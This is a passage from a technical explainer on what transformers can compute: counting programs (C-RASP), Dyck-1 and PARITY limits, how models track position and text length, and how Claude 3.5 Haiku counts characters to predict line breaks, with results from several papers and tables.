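| $K$, closing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $V$, violation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| $N$, violations so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D$, accept | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The "yes" at the fourth position is correct, because `(())` is itself balanced. On the unbalanced string `())()(`, it computes:

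| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$, opening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $K$, closing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $V$, violation | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| $N$, violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $D$, accept | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Both strings end with three brackets of each kind, so comparing the totals cannot distinguish them. The program rejects the second string because $N$ still records the two violations.

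In a transformer, the first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket. At the third position of the second string, the average is −1/4, counting the boundary token, and the MLP flags the position because the average is negative. The second layer averages the flags, which gives 2/7 at the end of the string. A single violation in a string of 1,000 brackets would give an average of only 1/1,001, so the second layer also has the problem of small margins.

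### What depth adds

The depth of a C-RASP program is the largest number of counting operations nested inside one another. MAJORITY has depth 1. The Dyck-1 program has depth 2, because $N$ counts positions where $V$ is true and $V$ depends on counts.

Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer with causal masking and a boundary token. The transformer works on inputs of any length, needs no positional encodings and has at most as many layers as the program's depth. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang study transformers that round everything to fixed precision except the sums inside attention. They prove that a transformer of this kind with $k$ layers can recognize a language exactly when a C-RASP program of depth $k$ can. Huang and colleagues use C-RASP to predict which tasks transformers will still perform on longer inputs.

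The exception for attention is essential because if attention rounded its weights down to multiples of 1/65,536, equal attention over more than 65,536 tokens would give every token a weight of zero. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers that also use fixed precision inside attention are equivalent to a much weaker fragment of C-RASP. This fragment can express fixed thresholds such as "at least five *a*'s", but not MAJORITY, which compares two counts that can both grow without limit. Real hardware has finite precision everywhere, so an exact comparison at unlimited length is an idealization.

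The answer of a depth-1 program can depend on the total count of each symbol and on the last symbol, but not on how the other symbols are arranged. The strings `()()` and `)(()` have the same totals and the same last symbol, so a depth-1 program must give the same answer for both. Only the first is balanced, so no depth-1 program recognizes Dyck-1.

Each further level of nesting lets a program track a longer sequence of events. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang show this with strings made of alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, such as *aaabbaa*, which has three blocks. The minimum nesting depth a program needs to recognize strings with exactly $k+1$ blocks is $k+1$.

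The proof treats a string as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for each *a* and a step up for each *b*. A comparison of counts divides the grid along a straight line. There are finitely many lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. Inside the rectangle, the innermost comparisons always give the same results, so constants can replace them, which removes one level of nesting. Repeating this step leaves a program of depth 1, which cannot detect the order of letters inside the last rectangle, even though the number of blocks depends on that order.

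They also trained transformers without positional encodings to predict which symbols could come next in such strings. Under the theory, $k$ layers can handle at most $k+2$ blocks in this version of the task. Two-layer models scored 100% with four blocks and 51% with five, and three-layer models scored 100% with five. Deep models matched the theory less closely. Ten layers should suffice for twelve blocks, but ten-layer models reached only 62%, perhaps because of training difficulties.

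### Products of counts

Comparisons in C-RASP are linear, so a program can add counts or multiply them by constants, but it cannot multiply two counts together. Sälzer and colleagues prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2026) that softmax transformers can express any Boolean combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, including nonlinear ones such as $n_a n_b > n_c^2$.

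A second round of averaging can produce the product. Suppose every position attends to the whole string and stores the fraction of *b*'s, $n_b/n$. An MLP keeps this number at positions that hold an *a* and replaces it with zero elsewhere. The average over all positions is then

$$\frac{n_a}{n}\cdot\frac{n_b}{n} = \frac{n_a n_b}{n^2}.$$

This simple version does not work with causal masking, because an early *a* can attend only to the *b*'s before it. Its margins are also smaller, since a difference of one between two products changes the result by $1/n^2$, or one millionth at a length of 1,000.

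Polynomial comparisons make these networks hard to verify. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Since transformers can check whether the counts in an input solve such an equation, no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether any input would make it output yes. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* extends this result to C-RASP, even at depth 2. A C-RASP program cannot multiply counts directly, but it can recognize specially arranged strings in which one count must equal the product of two others. No general test can therefore determine whether a switch can ever be triggered, though researchers may still be able to settle the question for particular networks.

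### Why PARITY is different

C-RASP cannot express PARITY, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. As a string of only 1s grows, a comparison between counts and constants can change its result once, but then the result stays the same. Once a condition settles on true or false, the number of positions that meet it either grows by one at every step or stops growing. Any comparison that uses this number must then settle too, and the same holds at every level of nesting. The correct answer for PARITY never settles, because it flips with each new 1.

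Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) use algebra to reach a more general conclusion in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They state that C-RASP contains no non-trivial finite groups, which also rules out counting modulo three or any larger number.

Softmax transformers outside the C-RASP idealization have a related difficulty with parity. Hahn (2019) proves in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the output at the last position by at most $C/n$, where $C$ depends on the model's weights. Two long strings that differ in one symbol therefore receive nearly the same output, although their parities are opposite. As strings get longer, the model's confidence in the right answer falls to the level of guessing.

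The same bound applies to MAJORITY, but averaged over all strings of 1,001 letters, only about 25 of the 1,001 possible single-letter flips change the majority. For PARITY, every flip changes the answer in every string.

Hahn's result is stronger for hard attention, where a head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can then control where the heads attend, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. Flipping one of the other unfixed symbols changes the parity without changing the output. The same proof shows that hard attention cannot recognize Dyck-1. Softmax attention can recognize it because it averages over every position.

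For softmax attention, Hahn's bound limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy, since an answer can be correct by a tiny margin. Chiang and Cholak show this by constructing a transformer that recognizes PARITY at every length. It has two layers and two heads, a classification token at the start, and positional encodings that include a value alternating between +1 and −1. Let $k$ be the number of 1s and $n$ the length including the classification token.

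1. The first layer attends equally to all positions and computes $k/n$ and $1/n$.
2. Each position $i$ also stores $i/n$. The MLP compares it with $k/n$ and writes $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else, so the count becomes a pointer to a position.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether position $k$ is odd.

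For the string 10110, $k$ is 3. The pointer marks position 3, and the head that prefers odd positions gives it more weight. If $n$ is even, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. The score is positive exactly when $k$ is odd. With $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, its size is 0.00015, which corresponds to a probability of 0.50004 for the correct answer. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

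If the small constant added in layer normalization is zero, layer normalization can enlarge the score to any size, and the model's confidence no longer falls as the input gets longer. With the usual non-zero constant, Hahn's bound applies again.

### Why training does not find PARITY

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings, but none learned PARITY under any of the many settings they tried.

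To see why, they varied one weight in their hand-built network, the one that computes $k/n$. Its correct value is 1, and even slight changes make the network's error swing rapidly up and down. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 0.1% too large, the pointer lies halfway between positions 500 and 501, where the odd and even contributions cancel. If the weight is 0.2% too large, the pointer moves to position 501 and the answer is reversed. Gradient descent improves weights in small steps by following the slope of the error, so it gets little guidance when that slope keeps changing direction.

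Hahn and Rofin show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that the problem extends beyond this construction. A function is sensitive if changing single symbols often changes its value, and PARITY is as sensitive as a function can be. They prove that transformers computing highly sensitive functions of long inputs occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights ruin the solution, so training from random weights is unlikely to find it and tends towards less sensitive functions. This explains why PARITY is very hard to learn even though it can be easy to express.

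Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging theoretical result about learning C-RASP programs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* bounds how many training strings are enough to learn a given program. For Dyck-1, this number grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width of the network. But their learner draws random weights until some fit all the training strings, and the bound does not limit how long this would take. They have not tested the result experimentally, so it is only weak evidence about gradient descent.

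### A learned threshold in GPT-2 small

Language models also apply thresholds that involve no counting. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied one in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its predictions for the next two digits. A sensible end year is later than 1732, and the model gives most of its probability to numbers above 32.

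The researchers traced the computation with a form of activation patching, replacing the activations passed along one connection at a time with those from a matching sentence whose start year ended in 01. Almost any two digits are valid after 01, so if a connection matters, patching it makes the model more likely to predict years before 1732.

The important connections form a small circuit. Attention heads in the middle layers carry information about the start year to the last position. MLPs in the final layers then raise the probability of later years relative to earlier ones. Different neurons favour different ranges of years, and their combined effect produces a step in probability close to the start year. The circuit is also active in some sentences where it gives the wrong answer, such as those that give the year a war ended and leave the year it started to be filled in.

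This threshold depends on the prompt and is 32 in one sentence and 58 in another. GPT-2 receives the number 32 as a single token and has learned in training where it falls in the order of numbers. Unlike in MAJORITY, attention only has to fetch this token, not add up evidence from many positions, so the margin does not inherently shrink as $1/n$. Breaking lines at a fixed width combines both problems, because the model must count characters and compare the count with a limit that depends on the text.

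## How does a model know its position and the length of a text?

The last token of a thousand-token text is at position 1,000, so any way a causal transformer can obtain the position of the last token is also a way to obtain the length of the text. At earlier positions, it can obtain the length of the text so far, but nothing it computes there depends on how much text will follow.

Most models receive position directly, through position encodings. A learned absolute encoding is a separate vector for each position, which the model adds to the token's embedding. The residual stream at position 57 then starts with a component that no other position has. Rotary encodings, the usual choice in open language models, leave the embeddings alone. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$,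 the score between a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ depends on

$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q\cdot R_{j-i}\,k .$$

Only the difference between the positions remains, so a rotary encoding gives the distance between two tokens, but not where they are in the text or how long the text is.

### Position from causal attention

A causal transformer can also work out position without a positional encoding, by the same method RASP programs use to find a length. A head attends equally to all $i$ tokens up to position $i$, with a value of 1 at a unique first token and 0 elsewhere, so its output is $1/i$.

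Like the signal for a count, this one changes less and less, and between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it changes by only 0.000001. Extra weight on the reference token helps here too. If the first token has $\gamma$ times the weight of any other token, the output is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + i - 1}.$$

With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the change between the same two positions is 0.00025, or 250 times as large. A head that uses the first token as an attention sink can therefore distinguish late positions better than one that attends equally to all tokens.

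A model can track position only if the first token differs from the others. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that if a text consists of one repeated token and the model has no position encodings, every head at position $i$ gives each token up to that point a weight of exactly $1/i$, but its output is the same at every position because it averages identical values. Rotary encodings make the weights uneven, but the outputs are still identical.

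In ordinary text, the averages carry two further signals. The first is their variance. If the values vary independently from token to token with variance $\sigma^2$, the equal average of $i$ values has variance $\sigma^2/i$, so the entries of a head's output tend to shrink towards their mean as the text goes on. *LEDiT* (2025), a paper on an image-generating transformer, proves under similar assumptions that the variance of causal attention's output encodes position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes the second signal, the similarity of nearby embeddings. Under the same independence assumption, the averages at positions $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, have a correlation of $\sqrt{i/j}$. This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, which average almost the same tokens, and 0.32 for positions 10 and 100.

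Trained causal language models learn position even without position encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports experiments on such models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers could estimate each token's absolute position from the models' internal representations, and the models predicted text only slightly worse than models with encodings. Transformers trained to fill in missing words, with attention in both directions, did not learn position without encodings. This fits the derivation, since without a causal mask every position averages over the same tokens. The experiments do not show which of the possible signals the causal models use.

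### Absolute and rotary encodings beyond the training length

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) compare the two kinds of encoding on a task that depends only on position, copying the token a fixed number of places before the end. They trained one-head models on texts of 8 to 16 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 48. When the target was the token just before the last, the rotary model's accuracy fell gradually from 100% to 83%. The accuracy of the model with learned absolute encodings dropped to about 7%, compared with 5% for guessing, as soon as the text exceeded the training length.

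The absolute model fails because training never adjusts the vectors for positions after 16. Stretching the table of trained vectors to cover longer texts did not help. The rotary model keeps looking the right distance back at every length, but dilution reduces the target's share of attention to

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $L$ is the length and $\bar r$ is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target. The curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to their measurements falls from 0.87 at length 16 to 0.54 at length 48. Unfamiliar positions and diluted attention are thus separate causes of failure, even in a model this small.

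### Traces of absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encodings remove absolute position from the comparison of a query with a key, but softmax can bring it back. Suppose that a head's score depends only on the distance $d$ between two tokens, as some function $f(d)$. Counting positions from 0, the weight on a token $d$ places back is

$$\frac{e^{f(d)}}{\sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{f(m)}} ,$$

and the sum gains a term at every new position. If $f$ is constant, the weight is $1/(i+1)$. If distant tokens have very low scores, the sum soon stops growing and the signal disappears.

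Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, 2026) looked for such traces in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, three open language models with rotary encodings. They measured how much adding absolute position to distance improves predictions of a head's attention scores. Absolute position explained a further 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance on average, and up to 24% in one Mistral head. The effect was strongest at the first five positions and had almost vanished after 200 tokens.

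Removing the causal mask cut the average effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size, which suggests that the mask is the main source of the effect. But the mask is applied after a head computes its scores, so it can influence them only through earlier layers. Removing it also puts a trained network into a state that never occurred in training. When Ruscio and colleagues averaged the ratio layer by layer, 62% of the effect remained in Llama and 66% in Mistral. The size of the mask's contribution is therefore uncertain.

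The first token also contributes. It can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is identical in every text that starts with the same marker, and later positions can use it as a fixed reference point. With the mask removed, replacing the marker's embedding with a random token's reduced the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40% in Llama-3.2-3B.

No single direction seems to hold the rest. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts position reduced the effect by 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%.

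### How much a model has written and how much remains

To write a summary of a given length, a model needs to track how much it has written. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had open models shorten sentences and trained a small two-layer network to predict, from the activations, how many tokens the model had written. The predictions were best when the network used the attention output of the language model's second layer. For Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, $R^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.99. But the number of tokens written rises in step with position, so the network may have relied partly on position.

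To test whether the models use this information, Moon and colleagues multiplied the units that best predicted the count by factors from −10 to 10. In an example from Llama-2-13B, multiplying ten such units by −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19, and multiplying them by 10 shortened it to 6. The same changes to the ten least predictive units had no effect. But the 19-word summary was nearly the whole 22-word source sentence, so the intervention may have made the model less likely to leave words out without changing any count. Many models save memory by having several heads share keys and values. In these models, the method controlled length only after fine-tuning on the task.

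The number of tokens still to come is harder to represent, because it depends on text that does not yet exist. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this number in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes with two simpler methods. One always predicts the dataset median, and the other estimates the total length once, at the end of the prompt, then subtracts one for each token.

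| Prediction for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median | 70.2 |
| Estimate at the end of the prompt, then countdown | 44.0 |
| Probe at every position | 36.6 |

The probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In these cases, the activations contain information about length that emerges only as the model writes. At the end of the prompt, part of the estimate comes from superficial cues, since a regression on the length and wording of the maths problems achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

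The probe's estimate also rises when Qwen3-4B writes "Wait" and begins to reconsider an answer. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at each of 55 such "Wait" tokens, but fell by an average of 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. A probe that had simply learned to give "Wait" a high weight would produce the same rise.

Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24. This changed the average length of an answer to a maths problem from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and size of the addition. They chose the layer and range after trying several, and did not test random directions of the same size. The experiment shows that activity along this direction can change the length of an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it to decide when to stop.

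A model may not need to estimate the remaining length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, produce reasoning of different lengths depending on whether it opens with "First" or "Okay". Blocking attention to that opening token at selected later positions reduced the difference in length by 51% to 96% in three models. The opening token keeps influencing which words come next, and the length results from those words.

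### The same task in a longer text

A model that represents the length of its input might behave differently when only the amount of surrounding text grows. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models olympiad maths problems, either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare. The passage shortened every model's reasoning, for example by 14% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 51% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

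In a further experiment, they took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue, with or without added text from Shakespeare. The preceding reasoning was the same in every condition. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000. It also wrote "Wait" and "Maybe" less often with the added text.

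These results show a graded response to the amount of irrelevant text, but length may not be the direct cause. Rodionov and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant context. When tested with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant context, the model's reasoning was 2% shorter than with none, compared with 29% before this training. Long input therefore does not inevitably shorten reasoning. Accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, so restoring the length of the reasoning did not fully restore its quality.

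Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all distraction. They placed filler between the information needed for a task and the question, then masked the filler so that no token could attend to it. The masked tokens still took up positions. With 30,000 of them, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.8% to 41.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 97% to 47% on adding three numbers from a list. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance.

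Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, added the missing comparison with the same filler left visible. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to retrieve a four-digit code from one sentence in a 32,000-token text. It was right in 96% to 99% of cases when the neutral filler was visible, but in only 48% to 54% when the filler was masked.

Liu attributes the loss to the long gap in visible positions, which never occurs in training. High position numbers cannot explain it, because the relevant sentence and the question stood at the same positions in both conditions. Dilution cannot explain it either, because masking leaves fewer tokens to compete for attention. Masking also separates two signals that normally match, because the position numbers fit a text of 32,000 tokens while attention averages over only a few dozen.

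This does not settle the question for reasoning tasks, because Liu tested visible neutral filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens. In that test, visible filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 1.6 points, masked filler by 5.2 and blank space by 23.1. Blank space is evidently not neutral, although Du and colleagues used it as a minimal distraction in other tests.

Attention did predict failure when Liu filled the text with sentences in the same format as the relevant one. Across five small models, the logarithm of the share of attention on the relevant sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance stayed stable until this share fell to about 0.35, then worsened steeply. Most of the decline in performance came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item, which also leave the question without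 a single right answer. In texts without such conflicts, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

A task's position in the text also affects accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang (2026) found that some models became much less accurate when reasoning problems were moved from the end of a long context to the middle. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The copy makes the text longer, so total length cannot explain the recovery.

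### Three explanations and how to separate them

A model may behave differently in longer texts because it represents length and uses it, because relevant tokens receive less attention, or because the positions were rare or absent in its training data. Researchers can test each explanation with a different intervention.

| Explanation | Intervention | Held fixed | Result if the explanation is right |
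|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses a representation of length | Replace that representation with one from a shorter text | Text and position numbers | The model behaves as it does in the shorter text |
| Relevant tokens receive less attention | Raise their attention scores to restore their share | Text and position numbers | The original behaviour returns |
| Positions are unfamiliar | Renumber the positions to match those seen in training | Visible tokens | The original behaviour returns |

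Renumbering positions also changes the distances between tokens, which changes the attention scores, so an experimenter has to measure attention too. Replacing a length representation requires a control that makes a random change of equal size, because any large disturbance might alter the output.

The masking experiments change position numbers while keeping the visible tokens the same, so they give good evidence that unfamiliar gaps can do harm. The evidence on attention is weaker because Liu measured the share of attention on the relevant sentence but did not intervene on it. None of these fixed-task experiments replaced an internal representation of input length, so they cannot show that a model reasons less in a long context because it represents the context as long.

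## How does a language model count characters and decide when to break a line?

Lines in source code, old emails and scanned articles are often kept within a fixed width. A language model predicting where these lines break isn't directly given the character count or the limit. Its input is a list of tokens without their lengths, and the text rarely states its width. Gurnee and colleagues traced most of the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict these line breaks.

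The main example is a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. If the passage describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

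| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each token | 7 for "called" and its space | Embeddings |
| Characters since the last newline | 42 | Early layers, at the current token |
| Line width | about 50 | Earlier newline tokens |
| Characters remaining | about 8 | About a third of the way through the network |
| Length of the next word | 9 with its space | Late layers |
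| Decision | newline | Late layers |

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for these quantities with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They were probing for mixtures, such as token position combined with line width, that the model does not represent cleanly. They succeeded with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which decomposed the model's activations into 10 million features. They then identified the features that led to the newline using an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly the active features raise or lower one another on a given prompt.

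### Ten features and one curve

To study the count beyond a single prompt, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Ten features responded to the number of characters since the last newline, each over its own range. Two of them were active on the word "called", one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features distinguish large counts less precisely than small ones.

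The researchers also averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in a high-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points vary most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance. Along the first three, the points form a helix-like curve, called the count manifold. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows this curve closely, with slight kinks, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

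A curve in a few dimensions lets a model represent counts with vectors of similar norm while keeping neighbouring counts close together. On a straight line, count 150 would have to lie very far from count 1 for neighbouring counts to stand out from noise. Layer normalization makes the counts even harder to separate because it keeps only a vector's direction, and the directions of points on a line span at most half a turn. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small error in the estimate could not produce a similar vector.

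A simplified version with circles shows what the extra dimensions add. If each count $n$ is placed on a circle at the angle $2\pi n/150$, the similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is $\cos(2\pi d/150)$, which falls slowly as $d$ increases from 0. Adding two more circles, one that the counts go round twice and one that they go round three times, brings the total to six dimensions, and the similarity becomes the average of three cosines.

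| Difference between counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

The three circles separate nearby counts much better, but the similarity now drops below zero, rises again at 50 and drops once more instead of falling steadily. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in Haiku's average activations, probes and features. They show that it results from fitting a narrow peak of similarity into a few dimensions, because the best approximation keeps the peak's slow waves and drops its fast ones. Haiku's curve is not exactly a set of circles, partly because its resolution decreases at larger counts.

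The count is also imprecise after layer 1, where probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters, but "aluminum" exceeds the limit by only one character. Later layers make the estimate more precise, and the model gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. When the researchers removed the curve's main directions at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they changed whether the model predicted a newline by substituting a different count in only the six dimensions, at three neighbouring early layers.

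### How early heads build the count

The embeddings contain the length of each token, so attention only has to add up the lengths. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple head that could do this. At the start of a line, it gives all its attention to the previous newline, which acts as both boundary token and attention sink. Every further token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention away from the newline and adds a vector proportional to its length. The output is $\alpha$ times the number of characters. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the newline has no attention left after 20 tokens, and the head can't count any further.

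Haiku divides the work of counting characters among several attention heads. Each head attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different points in the line.

One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens. While it does, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens average about 15 characters. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, and the output favours a count of 40. The head then adjusts this estimate for the length of the tokens it attends to. Short tokens shift the output towards 10 to 35, and long tokens shift it above 40. Between these two stages, the output mixes the two estimates.

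The output of each first-layer head moves along an almost straight line, but the sum of these outputs curves because the heads write in different directions and change at different points. A single head could not produce such a curve from the embeddings, because its output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear map. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine this estimate, and 11 heads from both layers reach 0.97.

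This part of the account omits the MLPs on the grounds that the attention heads affect the count representation four times as much, which leaves the MLPs' contribution unexplained.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token has features for the width of the line it ends. The model has to compare this width, $k$, with the character count at the current token, $i$. An attention head can do this by computing its query from the count and its key from the width.

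This would not work with a single dimension. A head can only rescale or shift the two numbers before multiplying them, so at a given width the score would keep rising or falling with the count and would never peak near the limit. On a circle, a head can rotate one set of points against the other by an angle $\varphi$, which gives the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (k-i)}{150} - \varphi\right).$$

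The score now depends only on the number of characters remaining, $k-i$. With a rotation of 12 degrees, it peaks when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide.

Haiku has attention heads that do this with its more complicated curves, and Gurnee and colleagues call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the highest similarity is close to 1, and it occurs where the count is slightly below the width. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer show almost none of this pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the previous newline when the line is nearly full.

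One head cannot distinguish every distance to the line limit, because its output rises and falls as the line fills up. The first boundary head, for example, produces similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other heads in the same layer rotate the curves by different amounts. One head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and the other's between 5 and 15. Together, the three outputs trace a two-dimensional curve on which the distances to the limit are evenly spaced. Similar groups of about three heads occur in several layers.

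The researchers repeated their interventions on this two-dimensional space. Removing it mainly hurt the model's newline predictions, as before, and substituting a different number of remaining characters in the "aluminum" prompt changed the probability of a newline.

### Testing whether the next word fits

The boundary heads' output is the same whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum". Other features represent the word that the model is about to predict. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining, $r$, and the length of the next token, $\ell$, along almost perpendicular directions.

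This arrangement makes the last step easy. If $r$ is one coordinate and $\ell$ another, the cases where the word is too long lie on one side of the line $\ell = r$. The model only needs the sign of $\ell - r$, and a linear map can compute that difference. With 8 characters remaining, the difference is $9 - 8 = 1$ for "aluminum" and $4 - 8 = -4$ for "tin".

Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, using a three-dimensional projection of the activations. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means it correctly ranks a random place where the line breaks against a random place where it does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the projection and some from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

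Individual features also reflect the comparison. Some are active only if the likely next word is too long, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word just fits, and they lower it. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long and transfer it to the newline. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line differ greatly from its predictions for the same text without line breaks, which suggests that it does not do this.

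### Disrupting the count with two characters

Some of the heads that measure line width normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes between versions of a file, these heads instead attend to the string `@@`, which marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers predicted that the same string would disrupt the count in ordinary prose.

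Inserting `@@` into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, made the heads divide their attention between the previous newline and `@@`, and the model no longer favoured a newline. The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two lines was longer.

Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly delimiters or fragments of code, and many of them also drew attention away from the newline. This agrees with the proposed mechanism, and it is stronger evidence because the prediction came first. But delimiters may also lower the probability by making the text look like code, which has different rules for line breaks, and the correlation with attention does not rule this out.

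### What remains unexplained in Haiku

The largest gap in this explanation is how the model estimates the line width. The two finished lines of the "aluminum" prompt have 49 and 47 characters. The first line had no room for the next word, "the", so the limit is between 49 and 52 characters, and a line of 51 might still be allowed. The model could use the length of the longest line so far, which is 49, or a weighted average of recent lines, which is about 48. Both estimates lead to a newline here, so this example does not show which method Haiku uses, and Gurnee and colleagues did not determine it.

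They also did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its count, documents whose width changes, words made of several tokens, or cases where several next words of different lengths are likely. Count and width are not fully separate. Among the features that respond at 20 to 45 characters, one responds more strongly to wide lines and another to lines that are almost full.

### The same curve in open models

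Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place and trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe | Variance in three directions |
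|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (Gemma-3 models) | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (GPT-2 models) | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

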